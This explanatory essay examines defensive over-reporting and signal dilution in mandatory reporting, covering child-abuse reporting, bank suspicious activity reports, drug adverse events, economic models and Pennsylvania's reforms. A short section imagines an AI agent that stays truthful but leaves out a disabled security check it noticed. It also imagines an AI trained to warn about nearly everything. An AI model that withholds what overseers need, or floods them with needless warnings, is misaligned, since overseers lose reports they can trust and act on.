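# Defensive over-reporting and signal dilution in mandatory reporting

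## What is a mandatory report, and when is it defensive?

A mandatory reporting regime requires certain people or firms to tell an authority about a suspected harm. In the United States, teachers and doctors must report suspected child abuse, banks must report transactions that look criminal, and drug companies must report illnesses that patients develop after taking their products. The people best placed to notice a harm often have reasons not to report it, such as fear of losing a client, so the law usually punishes failure to report.

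A person who fears being punished for failing to report can avoid the penalty by reporting nearly everything, including cases she thinks are probably innocent. A defensive report is one filed mainly to protect the reporter from blame or penalty. If many weak reports arrive in the same form as the serious ones, each report carries less information about whether anything is wrong. This loss of information is called signal dilution, and it may lead the authority to overlook serious cases. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and people who argue about it often conflate several claims that need different evidence.

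### The parts of a reporting regime

Any mandatory reporting regime has to specify who must report, how much suspicion triggers the duty, what the penalty is for not reporting, what happens to someone who reports honestly but is wrong, and who receives the report.

Some US states require many more people to report suspected child abuse than others do. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal summary of state laws, about 46 states name particular professions, mostly ones that involve frequent contact with children. Twelve states include commercial film or photograph processors, and six include computer technicians. About 17 states require everyone who suspects abuse to report it.

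The legal trigger is usually a phrase such as "reason to suspect", which doesn't specify whether a one-in-fifty chance is enough or whether it must be one in two. The reporting threshold, the level of suspicion at which a reporter actually files, is what matters to the authority receiving the report. It can be much lower than the law requires.

Small differences in wording can greatly change what must be reported, as two rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations show. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* generally requires a company that sells an approved drug to tell the regulator within 15 days about any serious event not listed on the drug's label, "whether or not considered drug related". *IND safety reporting*, which covers clinical trials, requires the company running the trial to report a serious, unexpected event only if some evidence suggests that the drug caused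 it. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction strongly linked to drugs, is enough evidence, but a single heart attack in a trial of elderly patients ordinarily isn't, because such patients have heart attacks anyway. The company waits until an analysis of the trial shows more heart attacks in the group taking the drug. Once the drug is on sale, if a doctor writes to the company about a single heart attack, the company must generally report it within 15 days unless the label already lists heart attacks.

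Penalties need to be considered alongside immunity. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Immunity for Persons Who Report Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), every US state gives some immunity to people who report suspected child abuse in good faith, even when investigators cannot fully confirm the allegation. About 17 states also presume good faith unless someone proves otherwise. Laws against false reporting mostly apply only to people who lied. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse* (2019) describes an unusual exception in Iowa, where a person who makes more than three meritless reports about the same child or the same alleged abuser may face criminal charges.

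A professional with a doubtful case can usually be penalised legally for not reporting it, but not for reporting it. Filing may take an hour on the phone and lose her the family's trust, but a needless investigation mostly burdens the family and the investigators. Economists have modelled how larger fines for not reporting can lead professionals to file too many reports.

The recipient is the body or person that receives the reports and must decide which to act on. Signal dilution matters mainly because recipients have limited staff and can't look into every report.

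### Child abuse, banks and drugs

Professionals who suspect child abuse report it to their state's child protection agency, often through a hotline. They give the facts that made them suspicious but, as Child Welfare Information Gateway notes, they don't have to prove abuse. A report is substantiated if an investigation confirms it to the legal standard of proof, so an unsubstantiated report may still be true. As of 2019, about 49 states penalized mandatory reporters who knowingly or wilfully failed to report, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway. Where the reporting law specifies a sentence, it ranges from 30 days to 5 years in jail and from $300 to $10,000 in fines, and in seven states the reporter may also have to pay damages. Florida can charge the reporter with a felony and fine a college up to $1 million. Because the failure must be knowing or wilful, a teacher who honestly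 misses the signs has generally committed no crime, but a nervous teacher may still fear prosecution.

Banks file suspicious activity reports, or SARs, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects financial intelligence. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a report on any transaction of at least $5,000 that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" involves criminal money or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. A transaction that is unusual for the customer also qualifies if the bank can't find a reasonable explanation for it. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it still has to identify a suspect, and it may not tell the customer. Federal law protects the bank from civil liability, even for a report it files voluntarily on activity below the threshold, according to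 the FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use.

A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report. In October 2024 FinCEN imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty on TD Bank, in part for not filing SARs on thousands of transactions worth about $1.5 billion. In August 2026 it fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, in part for failing to report hundreds of suspicious transactions on time. Both firms admitted wilful violations after years of deficient monitoring, so neither case shows that a bank risks such sums over one honest misjudgement. According to the FFIEC manual, no bank can detect every illicit transaction. But examiners do review individual filing decisions, so a compliance officer may well prefer to file.

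In drug safety, mandatory reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and cover adverse events, which are harmful medical events after use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused them. The FDA says it has processed about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates. Companies report serious events not listed on the label within 15 days and most others in periodic batches. The FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* lists only four requirements for a valid report: an identifiable patient, a suspect product, an event and an identifiable reporter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that fails to keep records and report can lose its approval to sell the drug, but reporting does not require it to admit that the drug did any harm.

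For drugs, the FDA relies on voluntary reports from clinicians, as its *Reporting By Health Professionals* explains. Vaccines are an exception, since the law requires health professionals to report certain events after vaccination to VAERS, a separate national warning system. For most suspected side effects, then, the prescribing doctor doesn't face the penalty that the manufacturer does.

### What happens when the threshold falls

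Suppose a reporter sees 100,000 cases and the harm is present in 1% of them, or 1,000. That 1% is the base rate. She flags 90% of the real cases, which is her sensitivity, and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

She therefore files 900 true reports and leaves 100 misses, which are true cases that nobody reports. She also reports 10% of the 99,000 harmless cases, which adds 9,900 false alarms, or reports where no harm is present. Her precision, the share of her reports that are true, is 900 out of 10,800, or 8.3%. When a harm is rare, even a fairly good judge who is neither frightened nor careless produces mostly false alarms.

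Now suppose a new penalty makes her nervous. She lowers her threshold until she catches 98% of the real cases and wrongly flags 40% of the rest.

| | Original threshold | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 39,600 |
| All reports | 10,800 | 40,580 |
| Misses | 100 | 20 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| Real cases found in 5,000 random investigations | about 417 | about 121 |

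The last row assumes a recipient who can investigate only 5,000 reports and picks them at random. After the threshold is lowered, the recipient finds fewer than a third as many real cases as before, even though the reports include more of them. The lower threshold adds 29,780 reports, of which only 80, or about one in 370, are true. That rate is lower than the one in 100 the recipient would get by picking at random from all 100,000 cases.

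The fall happens only if the recipient cannot tell strong reports from weak ones. If the reporter marked every report as strong or weak, the recipient could set aside the 29,780 weak ones, investigate 5,000 strong ones and find about 417 real cases, as before. The extra reports would then do little harm, and a few might help later if a second report came in about the same person.

Which threshold finds more real cases also depends on how many reports the recipient can investigate. With enough staff to investigate every report, it would find 980 real cases under the lowered threshold and 900 under the original. If it picked reports at random under the lowered threshold, it would have to investigate roughly 37,300 of the 40,580 to find more than 900. These numbers are invented, and real agencies don't pick reports at random. How well they can sort reports is one of the main things to look for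 in the evidence.

### Many reports, false reports and defensive reports

Someone who complains about over-reporting may mean that there are many reports, that many of them are false, or that people file them out of fear. Any of these can be true without the others.

A count of filings shows little beyond how many reports were made. It can rise because the harm has become more common, because the law has added new groups of reporters, or because reporters have lowered their thresholds.

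Showing that many reports are false is harder, because someone has to investigate them. Child protection researchers use substantiation as an imperfect measure of whether a report was true. In *Preventing Child Abuse*, the physician and historian Mical Raz describes a study that compared US states where every adult must report with states where the duty is narrower. States with the universal duty had more reports from non-professionals, which were less likely to be substantiated, and did not identify more children at risk of physical abuse. These states may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison can't establish what the duty caused. It also doesn't show whether people reported out of fear. Raz describes members of the public who struggle with the boundaries of their new role, and a person who doesn't know what neglect looks like will file weak reports whether or not she faces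 a penalty.

Whether a report is defensive depends on why the reporter filed it, not on whether it is correct. For example, a school nurse might think a bruise came from football but report it anyway to protect her licence. Her report is defensive even if it turns out that the child was abused. If a neighbour reports a sincere but mistaken worry, the report is a false alarm but isn't defensive.

Motives are hard to observe, so the better evidence comes from changes in the penalty. If filings increase after fines rise, the added filings are mostly weak cases, and the harm stays about as common, fear is a plausible cause. Researchers can also compare reporters who face a penalty with those who don't, such as manufacturers and doctors in drug safety, although these two groups differ in many other ways. Interviews and internal records also help when people admit in them that they wouldn't have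 reported without the threat of a penalty.

Over-reporting means reporting below the threshold that would be best for everyone affected. Even good evidence of fear would not prove it, because a frightened reporter might have been reporting too little before. Judging whether the threshold is too low requires weighing missed cases against false alarms. In the example above, the lowered threshold produces about 370 extra false alarms for each extra real case it brings in. That looks like far too many if every false alarm sends an investigator to a family's door, but it may be well worth it if a false alarm only means that a computer compares two records.

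### When the reporter is an AI

Similar questions arise for AI systems that work for long stretches with little supervision. An AI can avoid deception completely and still leave out what matters. Suppose an AI agent tidying a company's code notices that an earlier change switched off a security check. The agent finishes the job and answers every question truthfully, but nobody asks about security checks, so the engineer in charge never hears about the problem. A forthright AI volunteers the information its overseers (the humans responsible for checking and correcting it) would want, so it would have mentioned the problem.

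Some people would therefore require AI systems to volunteer warnings. That would amount to a mandatory reporting regime in which the AI reports to its overseer, and its designers would have to choose a reporting threshold and a penalty for staying silent. If training penalises every omission but never penalises a needless warning, the AI may learn to warn about nearly everything. An engineer with time to read twenty warnings a day would then be in much the same position as the agency with 40,580 reports and enough staff for 5,000.

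## Why does punishing silence produce too many reports?

The best reporting threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the harm is present with probability p, silence costs p × C_miss on average and a report costs (1 − p) × C_false. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

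Elkan (2001) derived this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. The form used here is from *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020). Under this rule, it can be right to act on something that is probably innocent. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Medicine has an equivalent rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that a doctor who can't test any further should treat a possible disease when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one.

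### The reporter's costs and everyone else's

Suppose a needless investigation does 1 unit of harm to society and a missed case does 20. Society is then better off with a report when the probability that the case is real exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The reporter loses 0.05 units in time for a false report and 20 in penalties for a miss, so her own threshold is 0.05/20.05, or about 0.25%.

Now suppose she sees a case with a 1% chance of harm. Society loses 0.2 on average if she stays silent and 0.99 if she reports, so she should stay silent. But she herself loses 0.2 on average if she stays silent and only about 0.05 if she reports, so she reports.

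The reporter's penalty for a miss equals the whole harm that the miss does to society, but she bears only a twentieth of the harm from a false alarm. A lawmaker could make her threshold for reporting match society's by cutting the penalty from 20 to 1, or by leaving it at 20 and making her bear all the harm from her false alarms. Abolishing the penalty would go too far, because a purely self-interested reporter would then never report.

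These are average penalties, which depend on how often a miss is discovered. If one miss in ten is discovered, a fine of 10 has the same effect as a penalty of 1 for every miss.

### A bank that has to look before it can report

The threshold rule assumes that the probability of harm is already known. But a bank has to monitor its customers to learn how suspicious a transfer is, which is expensive, and it may not do so if penalties are too low. A fine therefore has to be high enough to make the bank monitor its customers but low enough that it doesn't report everything it sees.

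Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, gave the first formal analysis of this problem. His model has one bank, one government and one transfer. The formulas below come from his 2006 draft of the article.

1. The transfer is money laundering with probability α, the base rate.
2. The bank decides whether to monitor, at a cost of m. If it does, it gets a signal that the transfer looks either suspicious or unsuspicious. The signal is right with probability δ.
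3. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost of c. It can't file without monitoring, because a report has to contain details.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed. It then chooses an investigation effort, I, which is its chance of discovering the truth, and pays kI² for it. Prosecuting a launderer is worth ρh, where h is the harm that laundering does and ρ is the share of the harm that prosecution makes good.
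5. If the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F. It never fines the bank for reporting an honest transfer.

The government's optimal effort is ρh/2k times the probability of laundering given what it has seen. It investigates harder when a report is more informative.

Society does best if the bank monitors and reports only the transfers that look suspicious. The bank might prefer to save its money and not monitor. In that case it leaves unreported a fraction αδ of transfers, the ones that are laundering and would have looked suspicious. If the government discovers the truth about an unreported transfer with probability I₀, these extra misses cost the bank αδ × I₀ × F in fines. Monitoring costs m, plus c for each suspicious transfer, and suspicious transfers are a fraction p₁ of the total. So the bank monitors only if the fine is at least

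F∗ = (p₁c + m) / (αδI₀).

The bank might also monitor and then report everything. An unsuspicious transfer still has some small probability, β₀, of being laundering, so silence about it costs β₀ × I₀ × F on average. A report costs c. The bank stays silent about unsuspicious transfers only if the fine is at most

F∗∗ = c / (β₀I₀).

A bigger fine makes failing to report a real case more expensive for the bank but doesn't change the cost of a false alarm, so under the threshold rule the bank reports on weaker suspicion.

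### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of transfers are laundering (α = 0.05), the bank's signal is right 90% of the time (δ = 0.9) and ρh/2k is 1.5. Filing a report costs 1 and monitoring a transfer costs 5. Suppose also that catching a launderer is worth at least several hundred times the cost of a report, since otherwise the monitoring would not be worth paying for.

The bank finds 14% of transfers suspicious. Of those, 32% are laundering, compared with 0.58% of the rest. If the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, the government, with its best effort, has a 48% chance of discovering the truth about a reported transfer and a 0.87% chance for an unreported one.

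The formulas then give a range of fines that work, from about 13,100 to about 19,700 times the cost of filing a report. If a report costs $100 to file, that is roughly $1.3 million to $2 million. The fines have to be this large because the government rarely catches a bank that stayed silent. The table shows the bank's average cost per transfer at three levels of fine, with the government's effort on unreported transfers held at 0.87%.

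| Fine | Don't monitor | Monitor, report suspicious transfers | Monitor, report everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 5.18 | 6.00 |
| 16,000 | 6.98 | 5.84 | 6.00 |
| 30,000 | 13.08 | 6.45 | 6.00 |

At a fine of 1,000 the bank doesn't monitor, at 16,000 it reports selectively, and at 30,000 it reports everything. (Between about 1,500 and 13,100 the model has no stable outcome in which each side sticks to one choice. If the bank stops monitoring, the government investigates unreported transfers harder, which makes monitoring worthwhile again.)

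With selective reporting, the government prosecutes about 43% of all laundering. If the bank reports everything, the government learns nothing from a report, so it puts the same 7.5% effort into every transfer and prosecutes 7.5% of the laundering. It would do just as well if the bank reported nothing. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions the "information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue first rises with the tax rate and then falls. In the model, an excessive fine is worse than no fine, because the prosecution rate is the same and the bank has paid for useless monitoring and filing.

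Part of the gap between 43% and 7.5% arises because the government spends almost six times as much on investigations when the bank reports selectively, since better leads make the spending more worthwhile. But even on the smaller budget, it could prosecute about 18% of laundering with selective reports, more than twice the share it prosecutes when the bank reports everything.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the step in which the recipient loses interest. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, had participants play employers who could commit fraud, employees who could report it and prosecutors who could investigate. Employers had a reason to dismiss unproductive employees. When filing a report protected an employee from dismissal, unproductive employees filed unfounded reports, prosecutors became less responsive to reports, and fraud did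 not fall as the researchers had predicted. When protection depended on an investigation confirming the fraud, there were far fewer unfounded reports and less fraud. However, prosecutors were also less responsive in that version than in one with no protection, so unfounded reports may not explain the whole drop in responsiveness. The employees' motive also differed from the bank's, since they were trying to keep their jobs rather than avoid a fine for silence.

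### When filing is too cheap

A fine that works exists only if F∗ is no greater than F∗∗. Takáts shows that this requires

m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ).

In the example, the right-hand side is 7.6 times the filing cost. Filing costs 1 and monitoring costs 5, so the condition holds. If the filing cost falls by half to 0.5, monitoring can cost at most 3.8 for the condition to hold. It still costs 5, so no fine can make the bank monitor and report selectively. The fine can be no higher than about 9,900 to avoid indiscriminate reporting, but it must be about 12,900 to make selective reporting better than not monitoring. As the fine rises, the bank switches directly from not monitoring to reporting everything.

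The filing cost is the only thing in the model that discourages a bank from reporting an unsuspicious transfer, so cheaper paperwork can encourage over-reporting.

The example probably understates the width of the window for a real bank. Screening a transfer with software costs very little, while according to Takáts a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. If monitoring cost 0.01 instead of 5, the window would run from about 380 to 19,700, and a regulator would be unlikely to set a fine below it. The case where no fine works is more of a concern when filing becomes much cheaper than monitoring, as it might for an AI that writes a report in seconds.

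A filing fee is the obvious remedy within the model. With the filing cost at 0.5, a fee of 0.16 per report is enough to restore a workable range of fines. Each needless report makes all the others less informative, and the bank that files it doesn't bear that harm. Economists make the same argument for taxing pollution. Takáts suggests that the authorities could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee works by making each extra report more expensive. He also says that fees are generally necessary in a version of the model where suspicion and monitoring effort vary by degrees. But the fee also applies to useful reports, so it slightly raises the smallest fine that will make the bank monitor.

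### Should fines fall when the harm grows?

Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Suppose the harm in the example doubles. The government now investigates transfers twice as hard, including those the bank did not report, so it is twice as likely to discover the bank's silence. The fines that work then fall by half, to between about 6,500 and 9,900.

A fine of 16,000 used to be right but is now too high. If the government keeps it there, the bank starts to report everything, and the share of laundering that the government prosecutes falls from 43% to 15%. With a lower fine, that share could rise to 87%.

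Takáts applied this argument to the Patriot Act, the US law that strengthened money-laundering enforcement after the September 2001 attacks, and thought American data on fines, reports and prosecutions fitted the model. The argument assumes that some of the extra investigation goes into transfers that banks have not reported. If the government put all of it into reported transfers, a silent bank would be no more likely to get caught, and there would be no reason to cut the fine. When the stakes are higher, the bank's expected penalty for silence stays the same, because the smaller fine comes with a greater chance of paying it.

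### How realistic are the assumptions?

The model depends on the assumptions that the report is a plain yes or no, that nobody can check afterwards how suspicious the transfer looked to the bank, and that the bank faces no penalty for a false report. Real regimes meet these assumptions only in part.

The last of these is close to true in law, as the immunity rules for American banks and child-abuse reporters show. But dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* that needless reports can still damage a bank's reputation. Any such harm discourages false alarms and raises the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything. Since a bank is not allowed to tell its customer about a report, the harm may often be small.

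The assumption that examiners can't reconstruct what the bank saw at the time matters more. If they could, the government could fine only the banks that ignored a suspicious signal. A bank with an unsuspicious signal could then stay silent without risk, and even an enormous fine wouldn't produce excess reports. Takáts argues that the local information behind a judgement can't be reproduced later. He concedes that regulators formally punish banks for lacking proper procedures, but he thinks that in practice they judge a bank by whether it caught the transactions that look suspicious afterwards.

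A regulator can, however, check how well a bank monitors. To the extent that fines punish bad monitoring, as those against TD Bank and UBS partly did, a bank can protect itself by monitoring well and has less reason to file reports on everything. But when examiners review individual filing decisions, they bring back some of the pressure to over-report.

### Reports that carry a probability

The harm in Takáts's model comes mostly from the assumption that a report is only a yes or no. The suspicious activity report he had in mind is a three-page form, so it conveys more than a yes, but he assumes only that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows.

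If the bank in the example reports every transfer but honestly marks each one "32% likely" or "0.58% likely", the government can sort the reports by likelihood and again prosecutes 43% of laundering. The 86 unnecessary reports for every 100 transfers waste the bank's time but cause no signal dilution.

However, a bank that fears punishment may not mark its reports honestly. If a regulator blames it for marking a laundered transfer "0.58% likely", it will mark everything "32% likely", and the government will again be unable to tell which reports matter. The bank needs a reason to give its true probability.

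A strictly proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score only when they state what they really believe. A simple one penalizes the reporter by the square of the gap between her stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the harm was present and 0 if it wasn't. If she believes the chance is 5% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.0475. It rises to 0.25 if she says 50% and to 0.05 if she says 0%, so she does best by being honest. If the rule instead penalized her only when the harm was present, as a fine for misses does, her best answer would always be 100%.

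Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, design a scheme for banks based on a rule of this kind. The banks train a shared model for detecting laundering, and each bank earns credit according to how well its probabilities match outcomes that investigators later confirm. Under the paper's assumptions, a bank does best by being honest if the others are honest. This holds exactly in very large groups and approximately in smaller ones. In a simulation, welfare reached 54% of its maximum with no sharing, 56% with compulsory sharing but no scoring, and 87% with the scoring.

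Banks in this scheme are tempted to report too little, because each bank pays for the risks it flags while all of them share the benefit. The same rule would also punish exaggeration. But it can only score a probability once someone has found out the truth about the transfer, which in the worked example the government does for 7.5% of all transfers and less than 1% of those marked "0.58% likely". If the scheme counted every unconfirmed transfer as innocent, banks would gain by understating probabilities.

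### Can too many false alarms be worth it?

Takáts assumes that the bank's behavior doesn't affect the amount of laundering. When dalla Pellegrina and colleagues let the amount vary, they reach a less negative view of false alarms.

In the model, a bank combines the evidence about a transaction into a single score. The scores of launderers and honest customers follow overlapping bell curves with the same spread, but launderers score higher on average. The bank reports any transaction that scores above its threshold.

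Someone tempted to launder money compares the chance that the bank will report him if he does it with the chance that it will report him if he doesn't. The larger the difference between the two, the stronger the deterrent. If the bank reports every customer, there is no difference, so the reports don't deter him. The difference is greatest when the bank sets its reporting threshold at the score that a launderer and an honest customer are equally likely to produce.

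The reporting threshold that deters the most laundering usually differs from the one that produces the fewest mistakes. When laundering is rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so a bank can reduce its total mistakes by reporting less, even though this deters fewer launderers. In the model, the two thresholds are the same only if half of all transactions would be laundering when deterrence is greatest.

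To illustrate the size of the conflict, suppose honest customers score −1 on average and launderers +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the punishment is set so that 5% of transactions are laundering when deterrence is greatest.

| | Threshold that deters most (0) | Higher threshold (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest transactions reported | 16% | 7% |
| Laundering reported | 84% | 69% |
| Share of transactions that are laundering | 5% | 13% |
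| Transactions that the bank gets wrong | 16% | 10% |

The higher threshold produces fewer mistakes in total, but it more than doubles the amount of laundering. At the lower threshold, about 78% of reports are false alarms. But if a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the total harm from mistakes per transaction is about 0.31 at the lower threshold and 0.87 at the higher one. So a regime can produce mostly false alarms without over-reporting. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues themselves note that it isn't obvious why the two kinds of mistake should count equally. They also tested their model on Italian data and concluded that banks there had put deterrence ahead of accuracy.

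This model leaves out signal dilution. The authority that receives the reports sorts them perfectly, so a launderer whom the bank reports faces the same expected punishment however many honest customers it also reports. If more false alarms made the authority less likely to act on a true report, as in Takáts's model, that expected punishment would shrink as the reporting threshold fell, and the threshold that deters the most laundering would be higher. The two models differ mainly in how well recipients can sort reports.

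### Causes other than fines

A reporter may file too many reports even when the fine is moderate, because she doesn't know where the legal line is. Takáts describes the word "suspicious" as deliberately vague. Launderers can't learn a vague rule and work around it, and banks have to keep learning how laundering works. But a cautious bank also has to guess where an examiner will draw the line. If that might be at 1% or at 10%, the bank is safe only if it reports everything from 1% upwards.

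An attempt to reduce over-reporting in the United States and Europe may have backfired for this reason. It replaced fixed reporting criteria with rules that ask banks to judge the risk themselves. According to *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009), reporting rose in most countries and the quality of the information fell, because banks and other private reporters feared sanctions for staying silent. The Netherlands was an exception, so vague rules and fear of sanctions don't always produce this result.

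Lack of feedback can keep a teacher's threshold for reporting too low. If she never hears what became of her reports, she cannot learn that nineteen out of twenty were groundless, but she may well hear about a case she missed. If she learns only from her misses, she will tend to lower her threshold after each one and will have little reason to raise it again. This can happen even if she is not afraid, so her extra reports may be sincere.

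Finally, people judge a decision to stay silent after they know how it turned out. In the worked example, which is an extreme case, a bank that behaves exactly as society would like reports every suspicious transfer. It misses only laundering that looked innocent, so every fine it pays is for a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

Blame from colleagues and newspapers, and the reporter's own guilt, can act like a legal penalty for a miss. A teacher who decided that a bruise came from football, and later learned that the child had died at home, would suffer for it even in a state with no criminal penalty. Doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the ones the formula gives, and Djulbegovic and colleagues mention later versions of the medical rule that take regret into account. If a reporter mainly dreads being the person who said nothing, cutting the fine may not change her threshold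 much.

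## What do unsubstantiated child-abuse reports show?

US child protection agencies confirm abuse or neglect for roughly one in six of the children they look into. Agencies close cases in several ways, and failing to confirm abuse does not rule it out. Even so, critics of mandatory reporting often treat the other five in six children as evidence that people report too much.

### From a phone call to a finding

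When a teacher calls a state hotline, staff first decide whether the agency should respond. In federal statistics, the call is a referral, and it becomes a report only if the agency accepts it. According to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), an annual federal compilation of state data, agencies turn away referrals for reasons such as not concerning abuse or neglect, or containing too little information to act on. Most accepted reports lead to an investigation, in which a caseworker decides whether anyone maltreated the child. Some states instead send lower-risk families to an "alternative response," in which a caseworker asks what help the family needs and makes no finding about maltreatment.

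The newest edition of the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series, published in January 2026, covers the year to September 2024. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a critical commentary on that edition, agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals and accepted 2,058,720, or 47%. About 3 million children then had an investigation or an alternative response, and agencies found 532,228 of them to be victims of abuse or neglect. The rate of confirmed maltreatment depends heavily on the denominator.

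| Denominator | Share found to be victims |
|---|---|
| Children named in all referrals | about 7% |
| Children in accepted reports, counted once per report | 15.8% |
| The same children, each counted only once | about 18% |
| Children for whom an investigation ended as either substantiated or unsubstantiated | about 22% |

The first row assumes 1.8 children per referral, the average in 2023. The last row leaves out the 14% of children who had an alternative response and the 12% who were not alleged victims, such as siblings in states that look into every child in a family.

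Virginia's confirmation rate varies even more depending on the denominator. According to All Virginia News' *About 1 in 13 Virginia CPS referrals in fiscal 2026* (2026), the state received 105,145 referrals in the year to June 2026, accepted 40,859, investigated 8,090 and confirmed 2,512. Confirmed cases were 31% of investigations, 6% of accepted reports and 2.4% of referrals. Most accepted reports go to a family assessment, which can't end in a finding of abuse however bad the facts are.

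State rates also vary too much for a national rate to describe any one state. In 2024 agencies identified 1.2 victims per 1,000 children in New Jersey and 15.4 in Maine. According to Child Welfare Monitor, Maine is unlikely to have more than ten times New Jersey's rate of abuse, and such gaps are partly due to different definitions, screening rules and standards of evidence.

Hotline staff have the first chance to sort strong reports from weak ones, and they have become more selective, accepting 57.6% of referrals in 2017 and 47.1% in 2024. Yet the share of children in accepted reports whom agencies found to be victims fell from 16.8% in 2018 to 15.8% in 2024. That share should have risen if staff had mainly been removing the weakest calls. However, some states made maltreatment harder to substantiate in those years, which could have hidden an improvement in screening. Nobody investigates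 the rejected calls, so it is hard to know how many real cases they contain.

### Pennsylvania after the Sandusky scandal

Critics of mandatory reporting cite Pennsylvania most often. More than a decade before the Jerry Sandusky scandal broke, an assistant football coach at Penn State University told his supervisors that he had seen Sandusky, a longtime coach there, molesting a boy in a shower. Sandusky was convicted in 2012 on 45 counts of child sexual abuse, and an investigation commissioned by the university's trustees found that several officials had known of allegations as early as 1998.

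The state changed its law in 2014, and ProPublica and NBC News investigated the results. Legislators extended the duty to report to virtually every adult who works or volunteers with children, raised the maximum penalty for failing to report to ten years in prison, and widened the definition of abuse. Neglect had counted as abuse if it endangered a child's "life or development", but the new definition covered neglect that "threatens a child's well-being". Legislators provided no extra money to handle the expected calls, although county officials had warned that they would need it.

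State officials estimated that in early 2015 four in ten callers to the hotline hung up before reaching a caseworker. The number of calls alone caused this harm. Callers with serious cases were as likely to face a long wait as those with trivial ones, so some good reports may have been lost before anyone could judge them.

ProPublica compared the five years after the change with the five years before and found that the number of children investigated as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect rose by 72%, to nearly 200,000. Agencies dismissed the allegations for about nine in ten of these children but identified 6,000 more victims than in the earlier period. By these figures, about 84,000 more children were investigated, or 14 for each additional confirmed victim. The confirmation rate fell only from about 12% to 10%.

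The results were worse for sexual abuse, which had prompted the reforms. The number of children investigated rose from 29,766 to 42,366, while the number of confirmed victims stayed at about 10,400, so the confirmation rate fell from 35% to 25%. If sexual abuse was becoming less common, a constant number of confirmed victims could mean that agencies were catching a larger share of it, but that would need separate evidence.

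Teachers and other educators had a particularly low confirmation rate. Between 2015 and 2019, agencies dismissed the allegations for 24 of every 25 children educators referred for an abuse investigation. ProPublica gives no rate for educators before the reforms, so the low rate can't simply be attributed to the reforms. Pennsylvania's overall confirmation rate was already low in 2013, when agencies there confirmed physical abuse for 5% of the children reported for physical abuse alone, compared with 13% nationally.

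Supporters and critics of the reforms draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. Todd Stephens, a Republican legislator who helped lead the changes, points to 6,000 children who might not otherwise have had help. Rachel Berger, a paediatrician who served on the task force behind the reforms, told legislators in 2020 that the changes might have made children less safe by straining the system. The number of children who died or nearly died from abuse rose from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021. However, state officials said they had become more careful about recording such cases, and the fentanyl epidemic also began straining the system in 2017.

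Comparing the two periods can't separate the effects of the larger penalty, the additional reporters and the new definition, because all three took effect together. The scandal had also made people more alert to abuse. The new definition is the hardest problem. Because more situations now qualify, there should be more reports and more confirmed victims even if reporters are as brave and careful as before and no child is treated worse. Investigations of serious medical neglect nearly quadrupled after the reforms, to about 9,600 children over five years, and some of these cases would not have counted as abuse under the old wording. The sexual-abuse figures are more useful, since the change in the neglect standard can't easily explain them.

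The confirmation rate may also fall because agencies are overburdened. Raz cites studies suggesting that such agencies substantiate a smaller share of reports. An investigator with twice as many families to visit may miss abuse she would once have found, and the reports of that abuse would then be mistaken for weak ones.

### Comparing states with different laws

Comparing states in the same year avoids the problem of several reforms arriving at once, although the states may differ in other ways. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) makes the comparison Raz describes between universal and narrower reporting duties, using 2013 federal records on 204,414 children whose reports alleged only physical abuse. Of the states and territories it covered, fifteen required every adult to report and thirty did not.

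In the median place with a universal duty to report, agencies handled physical-abuse reports on 51 of every 10,000 children and confirmed abuse for about 4. In the median place without that duty, they handled reports on about 32 and also confirmed about 4. Neither difference was statistically significant, because report rates vary so much between states. Agencies confirmed 11.9% of reports under the universal duty and 13.9% elsewhere. Ho and colleagues still found a lower chance of confirmation under the universal duty after adjusting for the children's ages and family problems. This gap was nearly twice as large for reports from relatives, neighbours and other non-professionals as for reports from professionals.

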